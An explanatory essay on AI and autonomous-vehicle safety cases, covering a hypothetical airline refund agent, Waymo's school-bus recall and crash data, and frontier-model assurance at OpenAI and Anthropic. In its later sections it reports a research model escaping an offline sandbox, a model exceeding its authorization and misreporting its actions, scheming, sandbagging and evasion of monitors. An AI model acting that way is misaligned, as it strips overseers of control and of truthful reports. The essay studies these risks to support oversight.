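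Software can count how often the restricted lookup tool blocks the refund agent from opening another passenger's booking. This count is a useful leading indicator.

Other claims need people to check a sample. The airline's limit of £4,000 a month on wrong refunds allows the agent to choose the wrong reason in 0.25% of requests. An indicator for that claim could work like this:

1. Each month, clerks recheck 2,000 of the 20,000 chats, chosen at random. At two minutes each, this takes about 67 hours.
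2. An error rate of 0.25% would produce five errors in the sample on average, so the airline sets the threshold at five.
3. If the clerks find five or more errors, the claim becomes unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The airline immediately sends all illness claims to clerks, because illness is the only reason that pays extra.
4. Staff look for a common cause, such as a rise in tickets bought with two cards.
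5. The airline repairs and retests the agent, narrows the claim, or restores it if a larger sample shows that the breach was bad luck.

If the true error rate is 0.1%, this indicator will raise a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the rate rises to 0.5%, the indicator has a 97% chance of catching it in the first month. It is worse at catching smaller increases, and at a rate of 0.3% it would miss the problem in more than a quarter of months.

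Sampling is a poor way to catch rare failures. If the agent discloses one passenger's data a month, the sample has only a 10% chance of including that chat. The airline would do better to monitor the refused lookups.

The thresholds themselves can go out of date. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a shift in operating conditions may invalidate the calibration behind a run-time threshold even if it doesn't make the system unsafe. For example, a confidence score that picks out doubtful refunds in English chats may not work in Portuguese ones.

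### Safety cases that update automatically

A dynamic safety case connects claims to live data and engineering records, so that software can show which claims need attention. However, *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites a study which found that engineers mostly trace the effects of a change by hand, sometimes without any record of which evidence supports which claim.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Continuous Assurance Framework and illustrates it with a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Software reads labels on the claims to determine what to monitor. Some monitors check assumptions, for instance about sensor data. Others track a confidence score and reopen a claim if the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, an impact analysis sorts the affected claims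 into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide which evidence to replace first, based on its cost and how critical the claim is to safety.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part, which rewrites the argument when results from one of their two verification tools change. The run-time monitors are still a proposal. Their confidence scores would also need to avoid the problems that Graydon and Holloway found in earlier scoring methods.

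*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) presents a Composable Assurance Framework for AI products. It stores each piece of evidence as a record with the property, its measured value, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset. When somebody changes a component, the software recalculates only the records that depend on it.

Zhao's example is a chatbot that answers questions from a library of documents. If the company adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to 8,000 that are 95% accurate, the software calculates the new accuracy as

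(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 92%.

Once the chatbot is in use, a monitor checks a sample of 1,000 answers for factual errors. An engineer gets an alert if the error rate reaches 3%, and the software restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4%. In the example, which uses illustrative numbers, the rate rises from 2% to 5% and triggers both responses.

Zhao suggests that the errors rose because users had started asking about topics that the documents covered poorly. If so, automatically returning to the previous version might not help, because it would face the same questions. The 92% is correct only if users draw on old and new documents in proportion to their numbers. If half the answers came from the new documents, the accuracy would be 87.5%.

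Zhao acknowledges that some judgements, such as whether a system's values are acceptable, are hard to capture with simple metrics. For these, the framework can require a signed statement from a human expert before release. People also have to decide whether the list of hazards is still complete and whether the remaining risk is worth accepting, because a monitor can check only the claims that somebody has written down.

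### What a change should invalidate

A company can avoid repeating every test after a change if it knows which evidence depends on what. For the refund agent, it might use these rules:

| Change | Evidence to replace | Evidence that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Tests of how it chooses reasons and responds to attacks; calibration of its monitors | Code reviews of the payment service and lookup tool |
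| New instructions | The same tests of the model's behaviour | The same code reviews |
| New tool | Hazard analysis; tests of the tool together with the existing ones | Proof of a payment cap, if the tool can't bypass it |
| New fare rules | Payment calculations; correct answers for the test chats | Tests of the identity check |
| Twice as many requests | Expected monthly losses; clerks' workload | Error rate for each kind of request |

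A new model also resets the count of failure-free chats, though the old model's record may still serve as prior evidence.

Some dependencies are easy to miss, as a recall by the driverless taxi company Waymo illustrates. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, wrongly calculated that they were blocking a priority vehicle, and drove on.

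The feature had existed before. An impact analysis would have flagged the claim about school buses only if somebody had recorded that the claim depended on the prediction software. When engineers aren't sure whether such a dependency exists, they should treat test results about the system's behaviour as invalid until they have repeated the tests.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users first and expands only if the indicators stay within their thresholds. This limits the harm from a fault the tests missed.

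After *n* clean tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which can help set the size of each stage. If the company accepts at most one expected failure per stage, the next stage can have *n*/3 tasks. With 3,000 clean test chats, the airline could start with 1,000 real requests. If reviewers find no disclosures, it has 4,000 clean chats and can handle 1,333 requests in the next stage. Each clean stage adds a third to the total, so after 11 stages the airline would pass the 60,000 clean chats it needs.

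This works only if the test chats resemble real requests, reviewers read every chat and nobody changes the agent along the way. A small stage also can't reveal problems that arise only when many agents interact.

An early rollout stage can easily miss a fault in an uncommon situation. Waymo's faulty release went into broad use in mid-September, and the first known school-bus violation followed on 22 September. Suppose a car makes this mistake in one of every 500 encounters with a stopped school bus. An early stage with 100 encounters would have an 82% chance of missing it, however many miles the cars drove. Companies should require a minimum number of encounters with each important hazard before they expand.

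### Waymo's safety case and crash record

The top claim of Waymo's safety case is that its cars can drive without a human driver and without unreasonable risk. Engineers break down possible hazards, set acceptance criteria and assess the evidence before each release. The evidence covers the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. In one kind of test, they compare the car's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger.

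Waymo separates the decision to release software from the argument that its decision process is sound. Its Safety Framework contains the guidelines for approving a particular release, and its safety case includes an independent analysis of whether that approval process is appropriate. Waymo's public summary doesn't give numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't use it to check whether a release met them.

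Crash data serve as a later check on this process. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
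| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

Waymo plots its own 95% intervals on charts. The last column comes from an exact Poisson calculation using Waymo's published figures and treating the human rates as known.

The human rates come from police-reported crashes and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Crashes count regardless of fault.

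Crash rates must also use the same unit to be comparable. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods it has published in peer-reviewed journals. Anyone can download the data and link them to the crash reports Waymo must file with NHTSA.

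Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study isn't fully independent, because the insurer Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, a method that doesn't require mileage but can't show whether crashes are rarer overall. Its results agree with an earlier Waymo study.

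Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile on surface streets than the average human driver in the same areas. The evidence for serious injuries is weaker, because the published figures imply only about three such crashes. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't obtain the police report. Three additional serious-injury crashes among the missing reports would reduce the difference from 95% to 90%.

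The average human driver is also a fairly easy benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter. Waymo excludes freeways, where it has driven few miles so far, and says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths.

Pooling data from all software releases makes it hard to spot a bad one. If a new release doubled the injury-crash rate for 8 million miles, it would add about five crashes to a total of about 183. The overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82.1% to 81.6%.

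### What the averages missed

When a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the crash rate doesn't change. Waymo found this problem in its own cars through field monitoring and an analysis of rising violation rates. On 30 October 2025, its Field Safety Committee decided to release a repair outside the normal schedule. Waymo finished installing the repair on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known violation, and its Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a formal recall.

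This resembles the process of measuring, reopening a claim and repairing the system, but the cars kept driving near school buses in the meantime. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. The company refused, according to a district spokesperson cited in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Pausing service during those hours would have limited the risk while engineers worked on the repair.

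The Austin school district reported five more violations in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA hasn't reached a conclusion.

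At least one later violation involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car's system prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Testing only the repaired software could have missed this failure. The indicator should therefore count all violations per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, whatever their cause.

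Waymo's claim that its cars do better than humans around school buses is hard to assess without the number of encounters. Waymo says its cars have thousands a week across the country. By late January, Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations by Waymo cars in about half a school year. Human drivers there once committed more than 10,000 a year, or roughly 5,000 in half a year. Even against that old rate, Waymo would be doing better only if its cars made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met stopped buses.

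A single crash can also raise questions that can't be answered from an average. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison covers the reaction after the child appeared. NHTSA is also investigating how the car should behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, including its speed before she appeared.

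Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had a more serious failure in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but the software did it without detecting that a person was under the car.

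Cruise then left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted submitting a false report in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors. An indicator is of little use to a regulator if the company can leave out the worst part of an incident, so a safety case needs some operational data that the company can't edit.

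### What carries over to software agents

The methods used for driverless cars also work well for AI agents. A company can log an agent's tool calls, attach thresholds to the claims in its safety case and release new versions in stages. Restricting a software agent's permissions is often easier than taking a fleet of cars off the road. Comparable evidence is harder to gather for agents, because driverless cars have three advantages that most agents lack.

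The first is a countable unit of exposure. Miles vary in difficulty, but Waymo can adjust for where its cars drive. A vendor whose model does thousands of different jobs has no comparable unit, because a "task" might mean correcting a spelling mistake or rewriting a payment system.

Even for autonomous cars, the incidents and miles used to calculate a rate have to cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. The incidents also include near misses that a human driver wouldn't report to the police. The paper warns against comparing this rate directly with human crash rates.

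The second advantage is a human benchmark. The airline could build its own by checking a random sample of clerks' refunds before it introduces the agent, using the same reviewers and rules that it will use to check the agent's refunds.

The third is compulsory crash reporting. NHTSA requires driverless car companies to report even minor crashes, but most companies that use agents have no similar duty to report a wrong refund or a deleted file. Outsiders can also see many of a car's mistakes. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded the violations, so the district didn't have to rely on Waymo's account. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a log in the payment service or database that an independent auditor can read and the agent can't change.

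No public record of deployed software agents seems comparable to Waymo's. The closest is Williams and colleagues' study of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm or compare the chatbot with human workers. A company could start such a record by publishing, for each version of its agent, the number of tasks of each kind, the harmful errors that reviewers found in a random sample, and the error rate of people doing the same work.

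## Safety cases for frontier models that act as agents

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no operating record like Waymo's. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) concentrates on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer can't wait for such catastrophes to happen to measure its failure rate, so it has to argue in advance that the model is safe.

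In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues ask developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper doesn't address companies that build products on somebody else's model. The airline would still need its own safety case for the refund agent, because its vendor's argument about catastrophes wouldn't cover a wrong refund.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

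The simplest argument is that the model can't cause a particular harm. The developer chooses a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and identifies the steps the model would have to carry out. It then tests the model on easier versions of those steps. If the model fails the easier versions even with good tools and expert prompting, the developer infers that the model can't carry out the real attack.

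This argument no longer holds once the model passes the tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open unprecedented new ones. A system that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. In September 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, so it could no longer argue that its best model lacked dangerous hacking abilities.

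The argument weakens before that point. As models improve, testers need harder tasks, which cost more to build and leave a smaller margin between the test and the real harm. A model might also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests for agents also have to cover the tools and the other agents, because the agents in the July 2026 incident did things together that one of them probably couldn't have done alone.

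A developer whose model has the dangerous ability can argue that safeguards would stop the harm. The evidence then concerns those safeguards, including whether they still work if the model tries to get past them. This argument also depends on the model's ability, so the developer has to test the safeguards again with each more capable model.

The remaining argument is that the model wouldn't do the harm even if it could. It is attractive for agents, because a trustworthy model should behave well even in places that the developer hasn't secured. It is also the hardest to support, since a model that recognizes a test may behave well only there. (Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, which defers to the judgement of AI advisers that the developer already trusts. Someone then has to justify trusting the advisers.)

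### Anthropic's report on sabotage

Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" covering the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The case had to explain how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but in October 2025 it published a similar trial document, the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

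The report covered the risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low, but not completely negligible, for the models it had deployed that summer. The report focused on Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic gave two general reasons and was moderately confident in both: Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. The report therefore combined an argument from trust with one from inability. Anthropic didn't think these reasons were enough by themselves, and it also examined particular routes to harm, such as a model doing deliberately poor work on safety research.

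Suppose, for illustration, that "moderately confident" means 80% for each reason. If the two reasons failed independently, there would be a 4% chance that the model had both dangerous goals and the ability to pursue them undetected. But a model that could hide its goals from testers might also hide its abilities. If the two reasons always failed together, the chance would be 20%. Anthropic therefore needed further evidence that even a model with such goals and abilities would struggle to cause a catastrophe.

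METR, an outside organization, and a separate team at Anthropic reviewed the report. Both accepted the company's overall level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and the evidence. This result is useful because reviewers can agree that a model is safe for reasons other than the developer's. The disagreement made little practical difference for Opus 4, but it could matter a lot for a later model, because the developer will want to reuse the argument when the reviewers' own reasons, such as the model's limited ability, no longer apply.

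A reader also can't compare "very low" with an acceptance criterion or tell whether next year's "very low" means a higher risk than this year's.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

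The Chinese business journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process that OpenAI was introducing internally:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model, how it contains it and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
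4. While the run continues, monitors raise alerts. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report resembles the record of defeaters in Assurance 2.0, and it makes someone responsible for resisting confirmation bias. Because each veto is individual, a majority can't outvote a worried safety chief. But everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants the model, and each still needs a level of acceptable risk against which to judge the case.

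The technical measures include several that safety engineers want to see. OpenAI uses agents to find and repair faulty training tasks, because a model that earns a high score by cheating learns to cheat. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also block a run if the model recognizes tests more often than a set limit. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving, and people who read that reasoning to detect trouble would miss it.

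Records of the agents' actions go into storage that nobody can alter. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by changing parts of the training and rerunning it, and OpenAI should publish the conclusions. 卜 adds that staff can ask for the raw records and that the leaders of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model by OpenAI's employees or customers, so a complete argument for an agent needs more than a safety case that follows them.

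### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also describes the later stages. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives more detail on what models can access inside the company.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed environments without live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
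| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, company code and infrastructure | The model's alignment, controls around it and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' tools and, with the coding agent Codex, their computers | The model's alignment and controls around it |

The argument therefore relies more on trusting the model as it gains access to more systems and people. This is hard to avoid, because a customer can't use a coding agent that never leaves its sandbox. But it means OpenAI needs its best evidence of good behaviour when its strongest physical barriers no longer apply.

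Internal use has already exposed problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways when a limited group of employees used it. OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The staged release worked as it should, exposing problems while few people were using the model, but the failures also showed that the earlier tests were insufficient.

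An incident on 20 September shows why the speed of intervention can matter. A research model in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. According to IT之家, the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

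OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model that acts every ten seconds could take three or four more actions in that time, compared with 900 in the two and a half hours after the September alarm. The control room would have removed almost none of that delay if people spent it deciding what to do. The automatic pause might not have helped either, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and an engineer can acknowledge one and then take two hours to investigate. A safety case should limit the total time from the harmful action to the stop.

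OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research environment. This tests containment better than checking the settings does, but it misses any escape that those models cannot find or do not reveal.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but withheld it after internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with users, and it didn't always report its actions accurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". A different model was involved in the September escape.

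Both faults matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. If the refund agent cancels a passenger's seat without asking and then says it only checked the fare, the passenger may not find out until they reach the airport. The false report also undermines monitoring, because a clerk who reads the agent's summary would see nothing wrong.

The tests also showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorized actions. A developer that measured only the share of tasks completed could have seen the change as an improvement and missed the risk.

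Withholding the model is good evidence that OpenAI's review can reject a model. It doesn't show how many unsafe models the review would approve, and Jain's quoted comments include no failure rate or threshold that an outsider could use to check the next release.

OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. It will then need new tests that the training team hasn't seen, because the model may have learned only to pass the old ones.

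### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following the practice. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues justify safety cases for AI partly by their use in other safety-critical industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this history is no reason to use them for AI if hardly any of those industries' techniques carry over.

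Some of their complaints are about how safety cases are written. In one published sketch, the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on test results, with no argument explaining why they support it. Writing out that argument might have made it clear that no finite set of tests could show there is no risk.

A developer that considers only catastrophes has to decide when an ordinary fault counts as a hazard. Suppose training gives a model a slightly wrong goal. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this is a hazard from the start or only once somebody can foresee a certain number of deaths, and who decides. Engineers would normally record the fault as soon as they found it, then assess its likelihood and severity. This approach seems right for agents, since the habit of ignoring a user's limits might cause a small loss in one product and a disaster in another.

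They also object to separate cases for separate phases, such as one for a model's initial training alone, because decisions in one phase affect the risks in another. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they cover how developers build a model as well as its final scores. But a case for reinforcement learning that stops before deployment separates the phases in the same way. The November account links the stages through its reviews. To form a single argument, each review would also have to check that the next stage's assumptions match what the previous stage established.

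To show an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the model doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two hazardous events, one of which is deceptive alignment, where a model pursues some other aim but behaves well because it is under observation. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

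The example also shows how much evidence is missing. Feakins and colleagues cite, as a case of risk reduction, work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. The drop is hard to interpret if the model can recognize the tests. Feakins and colleagues would treat the remaining scheming as a residual risk for the developer to reduce further or accept openly.

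Some people who have worked inside the companies share their general view. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned in 2026. According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he criticized the company's habit of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear, and called for precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

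### When the system may work against the assessor

The opposite objection is that safety engineering is a poor guide to a system that might resist its developers. Much of the statistical method engineers use assumes that failures don't depend on whether anyone is inspecting, which is true of a cracked turbine blade. A scheming model might wait to misbehave until it is unobserved.

Even the formula for common-cause failures treats each failure as random, but a model trying to avoid detection doesn't choose its actions at random. If the model finds one kind of action that two monitors both miss, it can succeed every time. The assessor can then usefully ask how hard that action is to find, which is closer to what security engineers ask about burglars and hackers.

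MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes the broader argument that no list of worrying scenarios can be complete, because a system that surpasses people in unprecedented ways may produce outcomes that nobody could have expected. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of very advanced AI, accepts that developers can list such scenarios and watch for their early signs. Careful hazard analysis would make the list longer but would not show that it covers everything.

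Feakins and colleagues accept part of this. They expect formal proof and many of the engineers' quantitative methods to work poorly on models this complex and unpredictable. They also note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. But they think careful hazard analysis, documented decisions and control throughout a system's life remain useful.

The objection is strongest against arguments that the model can be trusted, because the assessor has to interpret the model's behaviour, which may be different when it is being assessed. It is weaker against arguments based on a limit that holds regardless of the model's goals, such as withholding the credentials for a payment system, provided that the agent can't get them another way. Checking whether it can takes a security expert as well as a safety engineer.

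### Should companies publish risk reports instead?

A company can also fail to produce a good safety case because it runs out of time. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) argues that a developer of very powerful AI would have to protect its model from theft by well-funded governments and show that the model isn't scheming. If such AI arrives within a few years, companies will probably do neither to the required standard, and a company that falls short is unlikely to stop on its own while its competitors continue.

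On this view, requiring a safety case may do harm, because a company that must conclude that its system is safe before it can proceed is especially prone to confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues report the related objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence.

A risk report gives an estimate of the risk and explains it. Unlike a safety case, it can conclude that the risk is too high. Suppose the acceptable chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% and the developer's honest estimate is 2%. The developer can't complete a sound safety case, but it can complete a risk report, from which the public learns that the estimated risk is 20 times the limit.

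The weakness of such a report is that it doesn't require any action. The same company could publish its 2% figure and release the model the next day. MIRI wants both an estimate of the total risk to society and a rule for halting any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. In reply to the original objection, Feakins and colleagues argue that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that the critics are describing the "paper safety" that engineers also reject.

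They are also wary of a similar-sounding method, the risk case, in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. OpenAI's dissent report keeps the useful part by having a second author look for reasons to say no, without requiring them to prove that disaster is likely.

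The two documents are compatible if different people control them. The developer could publish its estimate as a risk report, and someone else could decide whether the estimate is within a limit set beforehand, though at present the same company usually does both.

### Who can reject the argument

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move a model forward, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, in 2025 Anthropic planned to take high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind's internal safety councils were among the bodies that could approve its response to a dangerous capability. These bodies can stop a release, but outsiders usually learn of a refusal only if the company announces it, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

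Outside assessors have gained more access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models when they need them for an assessment.

Apollo's part is the closest to a review of a safety argument. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months on four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

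- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and attacks by testers don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

The claims about tests and internal use depend on the last claim. Suppose models had attempted subversion ten times. If OpenAI had a 50% chance of detecting each attempt, it would have only a 0.1% chance of missing all ten. If it had a 5% chance of detecting each, it would miss all ten 60% of the time, so finding no attempts would be very weak evidence that there were none.

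That last claim may be getting harder to support. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had dismissed all three, including Wang, who co-led its safety cases programme. They urged the company to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, and that it remained committed to outside assessors.

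The November agreements fall short of the promise. thezvi notes that the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to some staff. None of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but its first assessment covers one large training run. Transluce will see safety case documents but can't publish results about models that remain internal. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and say how any redactions affect its conclusions, but it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to use what employees say unless it can establish the facts independently. Publishing findings puts pressure on a company but doesn't give assessors the power to block its decisions.

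Regulators have more formal power, though neither the EU nor California requires a document called a safety case. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers that follow the voluntary code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must give the reasons the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, which is most of what a safety case contains. Providers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can later order them to restrict or withdraw it.

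California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework, but the company doesn't need an official to accept its reasoning before a launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both sets of rules, covers models it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. It therefore leaves out much of the training stage, where OpenAI has put its new safety cases.

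Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. California sued the company in November 2026, citing about 80 incidents that the state describes as a loss of control. A court could impose the outside check that these laws lack, but only on the company being sued, and in California's case only after the incidents have happened.

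OpenAI has proposed international technical standards for measuring what models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate. Each government would decide whether to write them into law. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the company doesn't intend the standards as a system of licences, compulsory pre-release checks or model approvals. A regulator could use the standards to criticize a safety case, but would need a separate law to reject one.
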